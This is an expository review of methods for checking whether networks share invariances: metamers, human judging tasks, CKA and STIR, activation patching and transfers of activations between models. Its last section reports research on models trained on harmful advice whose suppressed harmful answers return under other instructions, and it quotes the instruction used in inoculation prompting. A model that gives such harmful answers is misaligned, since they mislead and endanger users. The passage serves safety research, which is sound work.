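Raina, Leite and colleagues (2026), in *Generating metamers of human scene understanding*, used natural-looking pictures. Forty-five people looked at a photograph for one to ten fixations (pauses of the eye on one spot). Five seconds later, they saw a second image for 200 milliseconds and judged whether it was the same. Some of these second images were new pictures made by an image generator. The generator used a blurred copy of the photograph and the features that DINOv2, a self-supervised network, had computed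 at the fixated spots. People called 29.4% of the generated pictures "the same".

A picture therefore needed more than a natural look to pass as the original. Similarity in content, measured with DreamSim, was among the best predictors of a "same" answer, but the selected predictors together explained only 3.9% of the variation in answers. The generated pictures did not have to match the original's activations, so the experiment does not measure how over-invariant DINOv2 is.

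Another objection is that the search method, rather than the network, determines what metamers look like. Nanda and colleagues tested this by adding a second goal to the search. The table shows how often the metamer was closer to the reference than to the starting noise, as measured by LPIPS in place of human judges.

| Second goal | Standard ResNet-50 | Adversarially trained ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
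| None | 0% | 51% |
| Look natural | 16% | 46% |
| Look unlike the reference | 0% | 14% |

The last row exaggerates the effect because the search made the images look different according to LPIPS, the same metric used to score them. LPIPS was also much stricter than people, who had chosen the reference for 99.5% of the adversarially trained network's metamers when the search had no second goal.

The choice of search should depend on the purpose. Nanda and colleagues recommend searching without a second goal when comparing networks, since either second goal can hide differences between the networks. Searching for metamers that look wrong is better for finding faults, since one clear case is enough to show a fault.

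The starting image matters too, but mainly when people compare two metamers with each other. Broderick, Rufo and colleagues (2026), in *Foveated metamers of the early visual system*, studied simple models of vision that average image properties over patches, which grow larger away from the centre of gaze. They estimated how large the patches could be before people noticed a difference. For a model that averages the strength of patterns at different scales and orientations, the results were:

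| Comparison | Search started from noise | Search started from another photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Metamer with original | 0.065 | 0.068 |
| Two metamers of the same original | 0.252 | 0.114 |

Each number is the patch size relative to distance from the centre of gaze. Two metamers made from noise can look alike even when both look different from the original, so comparing them with each other makes the model seem to match human vision better than it does. Comparing each metamer with the original avoids this problem. The results for searches that started from photographs come from one participant, who was also an author.

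### Letting people guide the search

In Kamao, Ono and colleagues (2026), *MAME*, people's answers determine which image comes next. The method starts from a photograph and changes it in a direction defined by a network, to find the point at which people notice. It works as follows:

1. The participant sees the original and an altered version in random order, then one of the two again, and says which one it was.
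2. After two correct answers in a row, the next alteration is smaller. After one wrong answer, it is larger.
3. The size settles where two correct answers in a row are as likely as not. This happens at 70.7% correct, because 0.707² is about 0.5.

Eight people each completed 1,350 trials, 25 in each of 54 conditions. The conditions combined three layers of an adversarially trained ResNet-50, six directions of change per layer and three positions away from the centre of gaze. The directions changed texture, measured by how strongly pairs of the network's filters respond together across the image.

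People were less sensitive to changes based on the first layer than to those based on the middle and last layers. When people began to notice the changes, those based on the first layer had altered the images more by every measure used, including SSIM and LPIPS. Kamao and colleagues conclude that the network's early processing matches human vision less well than its later processing.

This can be consistent with the finding that metamers become less recognisable at later layers, because the two methods test for different errors. Feather and colleagues kept the activation fixed and asked whether people perceived a difference that mattered, which tests for over-invariance. MAME changes the activation and finds the largest change that people still miss, which tests for over-sensitivity relative to human vision. The same network can be too sensitive to fine texture in its first layer and discard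 too much in its last.

The result may partly reflect where in the visual field the images appeared. People see fine detail poorly away from the centre of gaze, and their thresholds for first-layer changes were about 40% higher at the farthest position than at the nearest. The study also covered only one network and a small set of directions. Kamao and colleagues, like Raina and colleagues, used an established image network, so neither study measures the invariances of the large multimodal models in use in 2026.

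### Designing the test

The task participants do should depend on the claim being tested. Recognition tasks are suited to testing whether people put images in the same category, but testing whether two images look alike requires a direct comparison. Participants can also match a metamer to one of several references, even when the inputs have no familiar names, as with abstract patterns.

| Task | Score from guessing | Used by |
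|---|---|---|
| Name one of 793 words | 0.13% | Feather and colleagues |
| Name one of 16 categories | 6.25% | Feather and colleagues |
| Match to one of three references | 33.3% | Nanda and colleagues |
| Say which of two images appeared again | 50% | Kamao and colleagues |
| Say "same" or "different" | Depends on the participant's habits | Raina and colleagues |

A same-or-different task has no fixed chance level, because some people say "same" more readily than others. The other images in the experiment may also affect their answers. In an earlier test by Raina and colleagues, people called the generated pictures "the same" as the originals 29.4% of the time. When the researchers tested ten more people with pictures made by the same method, the rate was 54.5%. The later test also included pictures generated from the fixated spots alone, which people called "the same" only 8.4% of the time.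 These may have made the other pictures seem closer to the originals. Researchers should therefore include identical pairs and clearly different pairs, and report how often people call each kind "the same".

The number of participants needed depends on whether the claim is about a whole layer or a single pair. Feather and colleagues calculated from a pilot study that 18 people would give them a 95% chance of detecting the smallest difference they cared about between image networks, and they aimed for 20. Each person judged hundreds of images, so the average for a layer was fairly precise even though few people saw any particular metamer.

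To make a claim about one pair, researchers need many people to judge it. Suppose people are evenly split between the old digit and a new one. At least seven of ten judges will choose the new digit 17% of the time by chance, but at least 14 of 20 will do so only 6% of the time. Researchers should also set the required level of agreement in advance. When Jacobsen and colleagues required 70% agreement instead of taking the most common answer, the number of alterations counted as successful fell from 55 to 48 for the first method and from 21 to 14 for the second.

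*Catch trials* are questions that any attentive person should get right. Feather and colleagues mixed 16 of them into each main experiment. In the image version, participants saw a category icon and had to click the same icon, and the researchers discarded the data of anyone who made more than one mistake. Before the main experiment, participants had to get at least 7 of 12 practice images right. Of the 417 people who took this practice test, 341 continued and 270 provided usable data, so researchers should recruit well above their target. Some of the practice images were metamers, which may have favoured people who are good at recognising distorted pictures. Screening with only unaltered images would avoid this bias.

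## Using a second model as the judge

A second network can judge any number of inputs, including ones that mean nothing to a person, whereas human participants can judge only inputs they can perceive, and only a few hundred each. If a search finds two inputs with the same activation in one model, but the second model gives them clearly different activations, the two models do not share that invariance.

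A disagreement like this could mean that the first model is over-invariant or that the second is over-sensitive. Researchers need a reason to trust one of the models before they can treat it as the judge.

### Centred kernel alignment

The most common way to compare two networks is *centred kernel alignment* (CKA), which Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, adapted from earlier statistics. The researcher passes the same inputs through both networks and records the activations in two tables, X and Y, with one row per input and one column per unit. After subtracting each column's average,

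CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of a table's squared entries. If each network has only one unit, CKA is the squared Pearson correlation between the two units across inputs.

CKA can also be calculated in a way that is easier to interpret. For each network, the dot products between every pair of inputs' activations form a table of how similarly the network represents those inputs. CKA is the cosine similarity between the two networks' tables. The networks can have different numbers of units because each table has one row and one column per input.

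CKA does not change if we reorder a network's units, rotate all its activations together, multiply them all by the same number or add a constant to a unit. Stretching some directions more than others does change it. For example, with four inputs whose activations are (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), doubling every value leaves the CKA with the original at 1, but multiplying only the first unit's activations by ten lowers it to 0.71.

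Kornblith and colleagues wanted this sensitivity. They proved that a measure that ignores every reversible linear change can't distinguish networks with at least as many units as there are inputs, if the inputs' activations are linearly independent. Large directions tend to be similar in networks trained from different random starts, but such a measure would give small, noisy directions the same weight.

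### Why a high score does not show shared invariances

Suppose one model's only unit outputs 1 when a photograph contains wheels and 0 otherwise, and another model's only unit does the same for headlights. In a dataset of two photographs of cars and two of trees, wheels and headlights occur together, so both models produce 1, 1, 0, 0 and their CKA is 1. But painting out the headlights would change only the second model's activation.

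Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2022) point out in *Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances* that invariance concerns what happens when someone changes an input. Passive observation cannot establish this in general, so more photographs of the same kind would not solve the problem. CKA is also symmetric, so it cannot show that one model ignores everything another ignores and more.

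A low CKA can mislead too. If one model numbers four kinds of input 1, 2, 3, 4 and another numbers them 2, 4, 1, 3, both distinguish all four, but their CKA is 0. *Measuring Learned Equivariance* (2026) also found that CKA fell after a relabelling that lost no information, while mutual information correctly stayed high.

Duplicate units can have a similar effect. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) proved that they can push CKA towards zero for networks that compute the same function. Suppose two networks contain the same two uncorrelated units with equal variance, but one network has ten copies of the first unit and the other has ten copies of the second. Their CKA is 0.20, and with 100 copies it is 0.02. Later weights can compensate for the copies, so the two networks can still produce the same outputs.

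### Similarity through inverted representations

Nanda and colleagues developed a measure called STIR (similarity through inverted representations) that tests invariance by changing the inputs. It uses a *reference* model, which determines the changes, and a *target* model, which may or may not respond to them:

1. Choose a set of real inputs, X.
2. For each one, make a metamer for the reference model, starting from random pixels. These metamers form a second set, X′.
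3. Pass both sets through the target model.
4. Compute the CKA between the target's activations for X and its activations for X′.
5. Repeat with other samples and average the results.

STIR(target | reference) = average of CKA(target(X), target(X′))

STIR uses CKA to compare one model's activations on two sets of inputs, whereas ordinary CKA compares two models on the same set. In the car example, if the wheel model is the reference, its metamers keep the wheels but have headlights at random. The headlight model might then produce 1, 1, 0, 0 for the original inputs and 1, 0, 1, 0 for their metamers. The CKA between these two lists, and therefore STIR, is 0.

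Nanda and colleagues tested STIR on ResNet18, a small image network, using 1,000 images from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They compared the activations just before the class scores. In the first two rows of the table, the paired networks differ only in their random starting values, and each range covers the results with either network as the reference.

| Reference → target | CKA between models | STIR | Worst-case STIR | Same class for metamers |
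|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary → ordinary | 0.967 | 0.56–0.61 | 0.06–0.09 | 35–52% |
| Adversarially trained → adversarially trained | 0.937 | 0.93–0.94 | 0.08–0.10 | 89–90% |
| Adversarially trained → ordinary | 0.536 | 0.51 | 0.07 | 56% |
| Ordinary → adversarially trained | 0.536 | 0.41 | 0.05 | 14% |

The ordinary pair has a slightly higher CKA score than the adversarially trained pair but a much lower STIR score. The last column supports STIR, since the two ordinary networks often put the same metamer in different classes. These networks are tiny by 2026 standards, so their scores are weak evidence about current models, but they show that two networks can have a CKA near 1 and still be insensitive to different changes in the input.

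The ordinary networks shared fewer invariances in later layers, while adversarially trained networks shared many in all layers. However, robustness alone did not make networks share invariances. Networks trained to about the same robustness by three different methods often had a STIR of only around 0.5 with one another.

STIR uses CKA, which ignores some changes that a test of invariance should detect. If a target's activations are 1, 2, 3 and 4 for the originals and 104, 103, 102 and 101 for their metamers, the CKA is exactly 1, even though no metamer's activation is close to its original's. Researchers can catch such cases by also measuring the relative error for each pair and comparing it with the error for unrelated inputs.

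### Why the direction matters

A model that gives every input the same activation shares all of any other model's invariances, but the other model does not share all of its invariances. STIR therefore needs a direction. (The formula cannot score this extreme case, since CKA for a constant target is 0/0.)

Nanda and colleagues compared three ResNet18s whose accuracies under adversarial attack were 51.5%, 34.6% and 0%. In every pair, STIR was higher when the more robust network was the reference: 0.93 versus 0.86, 0.51 versus 0.41, and 0.52 versus 0.34. They suggest that adversarially trained networks have better invariances and lack some of the bad ones that ordinary networks have.

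Another possible explanation is that robust networks' metamers differ less from the originals. In tests by Nanda, Majumdar and colleagues, people judged that nearly all of an adversarially trained ResNet-50's metamers looked more like the reference than like the starting noise, but few of a standard ResNet-50's metamers did. A target network has fewer differences to respond to when the inputs are nearly the same. In the extreme case, a reference network that copied its input would have a STIR of 1 with every target. A STIR score is therefore easier to interpret alongside a measure of how similar the inputs are.

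A larger study also found that much of the direction depends on general tendencies of each network. Ono, Yamashita and colleagues (2026) fitted models that use the features of 80 image networks, from 15 families, to predict activity in the human visual cortex (*Family-Constrained Metamers Reveal Symmetric and Antisymmetric Organization of Visual Encoding Models*). For each family, they made images that preserved the predictions of all its models at once, then tested the other families' models on them. An error of 0 means the prediction did not change, and 1 means it changed as much as it typically does between two unrelated photographs. The average error was 0.09 within a family and 0.41 between families.

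In one set of tests, VGG metamers preserved other families' predictions fairly well, but other families' metamers preserved VGG's less well. MobileNet showed the opposite pattern. These family-wide tendencies accounted for 90.7% of the squared differences between the two directions, leaving little that was specific to particular pairs. Ono and colleagues caution that the tendencies may partly reflect the search, since the families contained between one and 15 networks and some may have been harder to match. The results also concern predictions of brain activity rather than the networks' own activations.

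### Typical and worst-case inputs

An input usually has many metamers, and STIR depends on which ones the search finds. The standard version takes whatever metamer gradient descent reaches from random pixels, which Nanda and colleagues call arbitrary. In the worst-case version, the search minimises

‖reference(x′) − reference(x)‖ − ‖target(x′) − target(x)‖

so it looks for an image that the reference model treats as the same as the original and the target model treats as very different.

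For example, suppose the reference is the earlier layer (x₁ + x₂, x₃) and the target computes x₁ + 0.9x₂. For the input (3, 1, 2), the target's output is 3.9. The metamers of this input are (t, 4 − t, 2), for which the target's output is 3.6 + 0.1t. If inputs cannot be negative, t lies between 0 and 4, and the output stays between 3.6 and 4. Without that limit, t could be 1,000, and the output would be 103.6. The two models treat x₁ and x₂ in nearly the same way, but an unlimited worst-case search would make them look completely different.

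This helps explain why worst-case STIR was below 0.1 for every pair of ResNet18s, including the adversarially trained pair that scored 0.93 on arbitrary metamers. The search can exploit even a slight mismatch between two models. The formula also allows the search to accept a worse metamer in exchange for a larger distance in the target model. For example, if a change increases the distance by 1 in the reference model and by 2 in the target, the total falls. Reports of worst-case scores should therefore include the remaining error in the reference model.

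Nanda and colleagues use arbitrary metamers to compare models because the worst-case scores are all very low. Worst-case metamers are more useful for finding specific faults, since each is a concrete input on which the models disagree. Neither type measures how often the models would disagree in use.

### What fine-tuning changes

*Fine-tuning* is further training that adapts an existing network to a new task. Merlin, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *What Happens During Finetuning of Vision Transformers*, used STIR's direction to separate the invariances a network loses in this process from those it gains. For each layer:

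forgetting = 1 − STIR(fine-tuned | original)

learning = 1 − STIR(original | fine-tuned)

Forgetting is high if the fine-tuned network responds to changes that the original ignored, and learning is high if it ignores changes that the original responded to.

Merlin and colleagues fine-tuned an ImageNet-trained vision transformer to classify CIFAR-10 images. CKA between the earliest layers before and after fine-tuning stayed close to 1, which suggests that these layers hardly changed. But their forgetting and learning of invariances were both moderate, about as high as in the last layers. CKA and STIR also gave different results on which pretraining was more useful. Measured by CKA, networks pretrained on ImageNet changed more during fine-tuning than those pretrained on a similar set of small images, but measured by STIR, they forgot and learned fewer invariances.

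During fine-tuning, some invariances moved to earlier layers instead of disappearing. The invariances of layers 6 to 12 in the original network matched those of layers 4 to 8 in the fine-tuned classifier more closely than those of the classifier's corresponding layers. Comparing each layer only with its counterpart would count some of this movement as forgetting.

Both formulas assume that a layer's STIR with itself is 1, which is true only if the search matches the activations almost perfectly. Merlin and colleagues used 50 search steps per image, compared with 24,000 in Feather and colleagues' study. If the matches were poor, some of the apparent forgetting and learning would be search error. Subtracting from the layer's measured STIR with itself, instead of from 1, would help correct for this.

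### Matching several models at once

If some invariances are specific to one network, an image that matches several networks at once should contain more of what they all use. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* tested this by adjusting each image to match one network at a time, rotating to the next network every ten steps. One group had four convolutional networks (AlexNet, ResNet-18, ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt), which apply the same small filters across the whole image.

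About 25 other networks then classified the metamers. On average, they gave 41.9% of the late-layer metamers the same class as the networks that had generated them, compared with usually less than 20% in earlier experiments. The study did not test people, but Feather and colleagues had found that recognition by other networks predicts recognition by people.

The benefit depended on the type of network. Groups of ordinary vision transformers did not produce recognisable late-layer metamers. Groups of adversarially trained transformers produced natural-looking images, but other networks often failed to recognise them, so a natural appearance does not guarantee that another model will assign the same class.

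The improvement for convolutional networks is consistent with single networks having peculiar invariances, but matching more activations also constrains the input more. For example, the layers (x₁ + x₂, x₃) and (x₁, x₂ + x₃) each have a line of metamers for the reference (3, 1, 2), but the two lines meet only at the reference. An ensemble metamer would therefore have to be the original, even if one of the differences the layers discard did not matter for the task. A fairer test would compare the ensemble with a single network that has as many activations to match.

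The early-layer results also suggest that the search did not always find a good match. Other networks recognised only 47.7% of early-layer metamers, although these are usually close copies of the original.

### How reliable CKA is

CKA can be high by chance when a layer has many units and the researcher uses few inputs. If two networks' activations are independent and vary equally in every direction, their CKA is about d/(n + d), for d units in each network and n inputs. With 512 units, the chance level is 0.84 for 100 inputs, 0.34 for 1,000 and 0.05 for 10,000. Real activations usually vary mostly in a few directions, which lowers the chance level, so it is best to measure that level by shuffling the rows of one network's activation table. For STIR, the researcher would shuffle which metamer goes with which original.

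This correction can change a study's conclusion. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* re-examined evidence that language and vision models become more alike as they become more capable. Before correction, the CKA between the two kinds of model correlated at 0.86 with the language models' capability. Correcting for width and for the search over layers lowered the correlation to 0.45. A measure based on each input's ten nearest neighbours kept a correlation of about 0.85. That measure's chance level with 1,024 inputs is only about 0.01, however wide the networks are.

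Part of the bias in CKA arises because the usual formula includes each input's similarity to itself. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) describes a version that corrects for this and can range from −1 to 1, which reduces the bias but does not remove it. In *Centered Kernel Distance*, Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2026) prove that no formula can estimate CKA from a sample without bias. They show that a related measure, the squared distance between the two tables of dot products, can be estimated without bias, and that the number of inputs required does not grow with the complexity of the input space. Unlike CKA, this distance depends on the overall scale of the activations.

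Different versions of CKA may need different numbers of inputs. In *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024), most versions gave stable results with 10,000 ImageNet images, but one that emphasises close neighbours needed 30,000. The STIR experiments used 1,000 images and the fine-tuning experiments used 500. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures* also reviews work showing that someone can change CKA almost at will by shifting the activations of some inputs, without changing what the network does.

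No rival measure is best in every setting. *ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024) compared 24 measures on six tests, using 14 network designs and seven datasets. Two tests checked whether similarity scores followed differences in the networks' accuracy or predictions. Three checked whether the scores could separate groups of networks trained with different labels, different misleading clues or different amounts of *augmentation* (altered copies of the training inputs). The last checked whether nearby layers scored as more similar than distant ones. Over all the tests, CKA ranked first for language, eighth for vision and 11th for graphs.

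The augmentation test is the most relevant to invariance, because augmentation teaches a network to ignore particular changes. On a scale where 1 is perfect separation, CKA scored 0.90 for ResNet18 but only 0.61 for the language model BERT, and no measure scored above 0.62 for BERT. For vision overall, Klabunde and colleagues recommend measuring how many of an input's nearest neighbours are the same in both networks. STIR can use this or any other similarity measure in place of CKA.

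A different similarity measure may still not show whether one network can use another's activations. *Model stitching* tests this by connecting the early layers of one network to the later layers of another and measuring how well the combined network performs. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) found that CKA results can differ considerably from stitching results, even when both use metamers.

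### When two models share a fault

Two models may agree because they make the same mistake. A standard message-passing network gives a hexagon the same activation as two triangles if all the nodes have the same attributes, so using a second such network as the judge would never reveal the error. Shared training data can have a similar effect. If every car in the data has both wheels and headlights, two models could both learn to detect only wheels, and their agreement would not show whether headlights matter.

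Suppose each of two models misses 20% of the differences that matter. If their errors are independent, the pair misses only 4%, so agreement between them is useful evidence that a difference is harmless. If they always miss the same differences, the pair still misses 20%, and the second model adds nothing. The real figure is usually unknown, and a high STIR does not help to find it, because two models can score highly whether the invariances they share are good or bad.

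Disagreement between the models is stronger evidence than agreement because it shows that at least one of them can distinguish the inputs. The difference may still not matter, since a model that copied its input would distinguish any two inputs that weren't identical. But disagreement identifies specific pairs to check by hand or against a known rule.

A good second model differs from the first in design, training data and training method, and correctly judges test pairs with known answers. Researchers can use it to screen many matched inputs, then ask people to judge the pairs on which the models disagree. They should also ask people to judge a random sample of the pairs on which the models agree. If people find an important difference in 10 of 200 such pairs, both models are probably wrong about roughly 5% of the pairs they agree on.

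## Checking whether matched activations predict matched behaviour

People usually compare activations to predict behaviour, assuming that a model will respond in nearly the same way to two inputs with nearly the same activation. But a small difference in activation can change the response, and a large one can leave it almost unchanged, because the rest of the network determines how much each difference affects the output.

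### How later layers use a difference

Suppose a layer gives two inputs the activations (10, 0) and (10, 0.1). Their cosine similarity is 0.99995 and their relative error is 0.01 (a signal-to-noise ratio of 40 dB), so they would pass almost any test for a match. If the model's readout (its final step) multiplies the second entry by 100 and ignores the first, the two scores are 0 and 10. Changing (10, 0) to (5, 0) instead gives a relative error of 0.5 but leaves the score at 0.

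For a readout with weights w, the score changes by w·(y − x), which is at most ‖w‖‖y − x‖. A small enough distance therefore guarantees a small change in score, but this bound can be much larger than the actual change. When the first entry is halved, for example, the bound is 500 but the score doesn't change.

A language model that always picks the highest-scoring token changes its choice only if another token overtakes the leader. Du, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, give the exact condition. If token a leads with score z(a), token b overtakes it when

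Δz(b) − Δz(a) > z(a) − z(b)

where Δz is the change in a token's score. With scores of 5.0 and 4.9, raising both by 3 changes nothing, but lowering the first by 0.06 and raising the second by 0.06 reverses their order.

Du and colleagues ran the same prompts through the same models in two 16-bit number formats. Rounding differences alone changed the generated text for 49 to 100% of prompts, depending on the model and task. In TinyLlama-1.1B, the median gap between the top two scores was about 0.00001 where the texts diverged and about 5.9 at matched points in texts that agreed. The rounding errors inside the network were about the same size in both groups, so their size did not predict which texts would change.

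The result also depends on what counts as the same behaviour. On coding problems, Du and colleagues found that the two formats of Qwen2.5-3B produced identical text only 26.2% of the time, but 97.6% of the time their programs had the same outcome when run.

Later layers can also magnify a difference. If each of four layers multiplies it by ten, 0.001 becomes 10. Hinostroza, Toro Icarte and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity*, studied this by removing layers from language models, so that the next layer receives the removed layer's input instead of its output. They proved that removing a layer can reduce a model's accuracy from 100% to zero, however close to 1 the cosine between the layer's input and output is. In OLMo, layer 16 changed its input very little, yet removing it cut accuracy by an average of 66% across ten datasets.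 Among the middle layers of three models, the correlation between how much a layer changed its input and how much its removal reduced accuracy was only 0.15 to 0.46.

Even along a straight line between two activations, equal steps can have very different effects. Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, gradually moved the last token's activation from its value for one prompt to its value for another. When the prompts called for different continuations, such as "The house at the end of the street was very" and "The house at the end of the street was in", the output hardly changed at first, then jumped, then hardly changed again. When the prompts had similar meanings, the output changed steadily. The jumps were sharper in larger models, although the largest had only seven billion parameters and the Gemma models did not show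 the pattern.

### When a match fixes the output

Two inputs whose activations match exactly at one layer produce the same output if the later layers depend only on the matched activation. Matching a whole layer is enough in an image classifier whose layers form a single chain. It is not enough if a shortcut connection bypasses that layer, or if later layers also use other input, such as a graph's edges.

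In a transformer, later layers at the last token also read from other token positions, so two inputs whose activations match only at the last token can still produce different outputs. Gandikota, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *How VLMs Plan What's Next*, demonstrated this in Qwen3-VL-8B, a 36-layer model that processes images and text. They showed the model a strip of panels, each containing a shape and a letter, and asked for the letter inside a particular shape. They then copied the activation at the last prompt token from one run (the source) into another run with a different image and question (the target).

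| Layer of the copy | Answer in the target run |
|---|---|
| Up to 20 | Its own original letter, in at least 99.6% of cases |
| 23 to 29 | Usually the letter in its own image at the source's answer location |
| 30 onwards | The source's letter, in at least 95% of cases |

Copying the last-token activation from one run to the other at layer 20 made the two activations identical at that layer, but the runs still gave different answers. In layers 23 to 29, that activation specified which panel to read, and the model still had to get the letter from the image.

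The best layer for a comparison therefore depends on when the relevant information reaches the last token. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) traced this in Llama-3.1-8B for questions such as "what month is six months after August?" The number of months reached the last token at about layer 15, and the model combined it with the starting month at layer 18. Comparing last-token activations at layer 10 would probably miss the difference between "six months after August" and "two months after August".

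If two prompts produce the same activations at every position in a layer, the model makes the same next-token prediction for both, but the rest of its responses may differ. Each generated token passes through every layer, and in the earlier layers it attends to the prompt's activations, which may not match. Researchers who want to know whether the full responses match therefore have to compare the responses themselves.

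### The same function with different similarities

Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, worked out how far a network's activations can change without changing its outputs. They studied networks with two layers and no nonlinear step:

h = W₁x

output = W₂h

In a two-layer linear network, let W₁ and W₂ be the weight matrices and h the activation between the layers. For any invertible matrix Q, replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹ changes h to Qh but leaves the output the same, because Q⁻¹ and Q cancel.

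Suppose the task is to output the first of two numbers. One network computes h = (x₁, x₂) and multiplies the first entry by 1. Another computes h = (0.01x₁, x₂) and multiplies the first entry by 100. Both always give the right answer, but the activations for the inputs (1, 1) and (2, 1) have a cosine similarity of 0.949 in the first network and 0.99995 in the second. Networks can also have the same activations and different outputs. A third network could compute the same h as the first but output x₂.

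Braun and colleagues proved that fitting the training data perfectly places almost no limits on the similarities between activations. For example, they arranged the activations of a set of items in the shape of an elephant without changing the network's answers. However, the task and data completely determine the similarities if the network also minimises either ‖W₁‖² + ‖W₂‖² or ‖W₁X‖² + ‖W₂‖², where X contains all the training inputs.

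The activation similarities are determined if the network resists noise in its weights as much as possible, but resistance to noise in its inputs does not determine them. In the example, adding 0.01 to the first-layer weight on x₁ changes the output for (1, 1) by 0.01 in the first network and by 1 in the second. Training that favours small weights or tolerance of weight noise may therefore make activation similarity more informative.

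Braun and colleagues extended the result to a ReLU network with 1,024 hidden units, trained on handwritten digits. They rearranged the activations of 1,024 images into a picture of two elephants while keeping the predicted class of every training image the same. Some changes preserve the outputs exactly, such as doubling a unit's incoming weights and halving its outgoing ones, or adding units whose outgoing weights are zero. Such changes can make the similarities between activations unrelated to the task, but in this experiment they also made the network more sensitive to weight noise. The experiment shows that this mismatch is possible, not that training usually produces it. Before the changes, the similarities did reflect the digit classes.

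In *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues found that ordinary training can also produce image classifiers that perform about equally well but have substantially different activations. They proved that two models can have almost identical output probabilities even if no linear transformation brings their activations close together.

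Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, reach the seemingly opposite conclusion that representational similarity guarantees functional similarity, because they call two representations similar when they contain exactly the same information about the input. An ideal readout trained on either could then do any task equally well. The first two networks in the example meet this definition, since each one's activation can be calculated from the other's. But a trained model has a fixed readout, and applying the first network's readout to the second network's activation for (1, 1) would give 0.01 instead of 1.

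### Substituting one activation for another

A substitution test, often called *activation patching*, measures directly whether the difference between two activations matters to the rest of the model:

1. Run one input and save its activation at the chosen layer and positions.
2. Run the other input as far as that layer, insert the saved activation and let the model finish.
3. Measure the change in output, for example as the Kullback–Leibler divergence or the share of answers that change.
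4. Repeat with control activations, and in the opposite direction.

A small change in output has several possible explanations. For example, the model may need the information at a different position, as when Gandikota and colleagues copied the last token's activation at layer 20. To check for this, researchers can insert an activation from an input that calls for a different answer. If that has no effect either, the test is uninformative.

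The effect may also be small simply because the two activations are close together, as in Dasgupta and colleagues' paraphrase swaps. *Norm-matched* controls, which move the activation the same distance in other directions, can test for this.

Completely random directions are a poor control because real activations vary much more in some directions than in others. In an activation with 1,000 entries, a random change of length 0.1 typically moves each entry by about 0.003. If the readout multiplies one entry by 100 and ignores the rest, the random change moves the score by about 0.3, compared with 10 for a change of the same length in that entry alone.

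*Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (Lee and Heimersheim, 2024) showed that a better control can change a conclusion. Earlier work had found that replacing GPT-2's activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstructions changed the model's predictions much more than moving the activations the same distance in a random direction. This looked like a fault in the reconstructions. Lee and Heimersheim instead moved each activation in the direction of the difference between two other real activations. The effect was generally much closer to that of the reconstructions, though this varied between layers. They also found that controls that partly subtract the original activation have larger effects, which makes them an unfair comparison.

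A test is more informative if each kind of information that might transfer would lead to a different answer. Gandikota and colleagues designed their image pairs this way, so the model's answer showed whether copying activations had transferred the letter, the location or the request. Replacing the outputs of 16 selected attention heads produced the letter expected if the location had transferred in 85.9% of cases. Replacing the outputs of 16 random heads from the same layers did so in at most 0.1%. The researchers chose the heads on one set of pairs and tested them on 500 new pairs, so the choice of heads did not inflate the result.

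### Transferring activations between models

Activations that correspond closely across two models may still have no effect when moved from one to the other. Cárdenas Piepereit trained small networks to translate the middle-layer activations of one language model into those of another. For three pairs of models that read from left to right, the translated activation was closest to the target model's activation for the same question 45 to 50% of the time, compared with 5% for guessing among the 20 test questions.

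Cárdenas Piepereit then inserted the translated activation at the end of the prompt "Answer:" and let the target model write up to 25 tokens. A trial counted as a success if the activation of the generated text was closest to that of the original question. Control trials used the translated activation of a different question.

| Source → target | Correct match before insertion | Success after insertion | Success with wrong question |
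|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-0.5B → Phi-3-mini | 45% | 23.3% | 0% |
| Qwen2-0.5B → Mistral-7B | 50% | 0% | 3.3% |
| Phi-3-mini → Mistral-7B | 45% | 0% | 3.3% |

Mistral-7B's activations were as easy to match as Phi-3-mini's, but inserting them had no detectable effect on Mistral-7B's answers. The positive result is also fragile, because it consists of seven successes in 30 trials that used only ten questions, each repeated three times. Even the successes were rarely correct answers. For example, an activation for "What is the square of 9?" led to text about the area of a triangle.

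The failures with Mistral-7B could come from the translation or the place of insertion. Inserting Mistral-7B's own activation for each question, without translation, would help distinguish the two. If that also failed, the problem would not be the translation.

### Predicting when a suppressed behaviour returns

Activation similarity can predict behaviour well in some settings. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues, 2026) studies models trained on harmful advice in a narrow field, such as medicine. This training can also make a model give harmful answers on unrelated topics. *Inoculation prompting* reduces this effect by training the model with an instruction to behave badly, here "You are a malicious, evil assistant", and removing the instruction afterwards. But the behaviour can return under other instructions.

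Kwon and colleagues trained two sizes of Qwen2.5 on five such datasets and tested each model with 18 instructions. In the smaller model, harmful answers averaged 1.2% with no instruction and 48.1% with the original one. For each instruction, the researchers measured the cosine between the activation just before the answer and the average activation of the training examples. In a second experiment, they trained models to answer in capital letters and tested 20 instructions, such as "Write like a royal herald". They calculated the Spearman correlation between each similarity measure and how often the behaviour returned:

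| Behaviour | Model | Activation similarity | Text embedding similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | 7B | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| Harmful answers | 14B | 0.77 | 0.51 |
| Capital letters | 7B | 0.90 | −0.24 |
| Capital letters | 14B | 0.92 | −0.19 |

Text similarity probably did badly on capital letters because "Do not write in uppercase" is close in topic to the training instruction but has the opposite meaning. The activation just before the answer can reflect how the model is about to respond, which may explain why it predicted behaviour better.

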